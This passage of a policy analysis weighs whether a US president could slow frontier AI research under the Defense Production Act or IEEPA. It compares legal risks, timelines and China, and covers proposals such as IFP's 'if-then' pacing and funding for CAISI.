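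The reader argued that Congress wrote the allocation power to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centers do less would reverse its purpose. This is slightly overstated, because during the Korean War the government used the power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, which restricted what some manufacturers could make. But it did so to supply the military. A president who wanted to slow AI would have to argue that national defense requires less AI research, even if no defense project needs the computers.

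Of the four options, the compute shares fit the allocation power best, because they divide a scarce resource among different uses. A pause enforced by sending all computing power to customers takes the same form. The nine-month rule fits less well because it limits how a company uses its own software, and a monthly risk limit looks like ordinary safety regulation, which Congress normally has to authorize.

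Courts have had few chances to settle how far the president's powers under the Defense Production Act extend. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that presidents have barely used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War. The Mercatus Center reads the Act narrowly, as a tool for production and supply crises, and argues that even parts of Biden's AI order exceeded it.

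In practice, *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries in October. That is a broad use of the Act, but it still pays companies to produce more. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had extended the Act's powers only through September 2026, so a later order would depend on another extension.

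The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) looks like a weaker basis for slowing AI. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that it doesn't authorize the president to impose tariffs. The case matters for AI because of the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a vast new power. According to the AI Futures Project reader, the Court applied the doctrine to the president's own actions, made no exception for foreign affairs, and counted it against him that no president had used IEEPA this way before. No president has used it to slow a technology either.

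IEEPA is also meant for threats from abroad. Biden used it for the foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it's hard to see how it would cover an American developer using its own model on its own computers.

The tariff ruling doesn't decide what the Defense Production Act (DPA) allows. Rozenshtein notes that Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct parts of the economy, which makes it a stronger legal basis than the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But he thinks orders become harder to defend the further they go beyond priority access to existing products. A president could probably restore compute reporting under the DPA, and perhaps require disclosures like those Larsen and Dean want. An order to slow research would be much riskier legally.

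### Speed and the rule of law

People who favor using existing powers worry most about time. The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. On November 10, the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

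The reader who doubted the legal authority thought a rule under an existing law would take 12 to 24 months to write and could then face a lawsuit. A new law, a new agency and its first rules might take four to six years. Even after the Enron scandal, Congress needed about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days, both after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic, and could do so again, preferably with a bill drafted in advance. The first reader also wanted a bill drafted, and thought the AI Futures Project should make this its top priority.

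An emergency order could take effect immediately, but might not last. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act would comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, which a judge can do within days. If the order survived, the next president could cancel it, as Trump canceled Biden's.

The government may not need to win in court, because a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior. Emergency powers could therefore slow AI quickly, but they are also easy to abuse. Hegseth's threat in February was meant to remove safety limits. A president who used a loose reading of the DPA to order a developer to slow down could use the same reading to order it to speed up, or to favor a rival.

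Slowing down also reduces the United States' lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Either way, a domestic order would provide far less time than the decade in Plan A.

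### Building capacity first

On August 6, the day after the AI Futures Project's post, the Institute for Progress (IFP) responded to the employees' letter with a report that proposed putting off the decision on whether to slow down. IFP found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be.

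One proposal is "if-then" pacing. CAISI would determine in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to shift staff and computing power toward serving customers, developing new applications and safety work. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

In the meantime, IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside the companies. IFP also wants laws on incident reports and whistleblowers. It warns against creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, and thinks that a government with no plan might respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on data centers. Leicht, who expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, similarly fears that they may just shut down one or two laboratories if nobody has a workable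 method ready.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* for building capacity before deciding how to use it. IFP's plan makes this more specific by adding thresholds and a planned response, so that officials don't have to start from nothing when a warning arrives. Both approaches make sense whether AI research speeds up in 2027 or much later, because testers and incident reports would be useful either way.

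Officials could learn of a danger and still lack the legal power to stop it. If they learned of it in 2027, they would again have to rely on the DPA. Preparation would at least improve the order they wrote, since they could base it on tested thresholds and evidence that a judge could examine. An even better option would be to ask Congress now for a narrow emergency power with court review and an expiry date, as ARI has proposed.

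### From Congress to the president

The AI Futures Project's August proposals mostly rely on the president, rather than Congress, to act. Supporters would not need 60 votes in the Senate, but they would still need a federal government that wants to slow the country's leading AI companies. Trump has intervened against individual models but still opposes general rules. A plan that relies on his emergency powers therefore depends on changing his mind and on his successor keeping the policy.

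Plan A relies fully on federal action, with roles for both Congress and the president, and also includes a role for China. IFP's proposal needs Congress too, but mainly for funding, reporting rules and expertise. The November disclosure proposal depends least on the federal government, because companies could voluntarily publish audited figures and cap their research. However, they could still drop the cap when a competitor got ahead.
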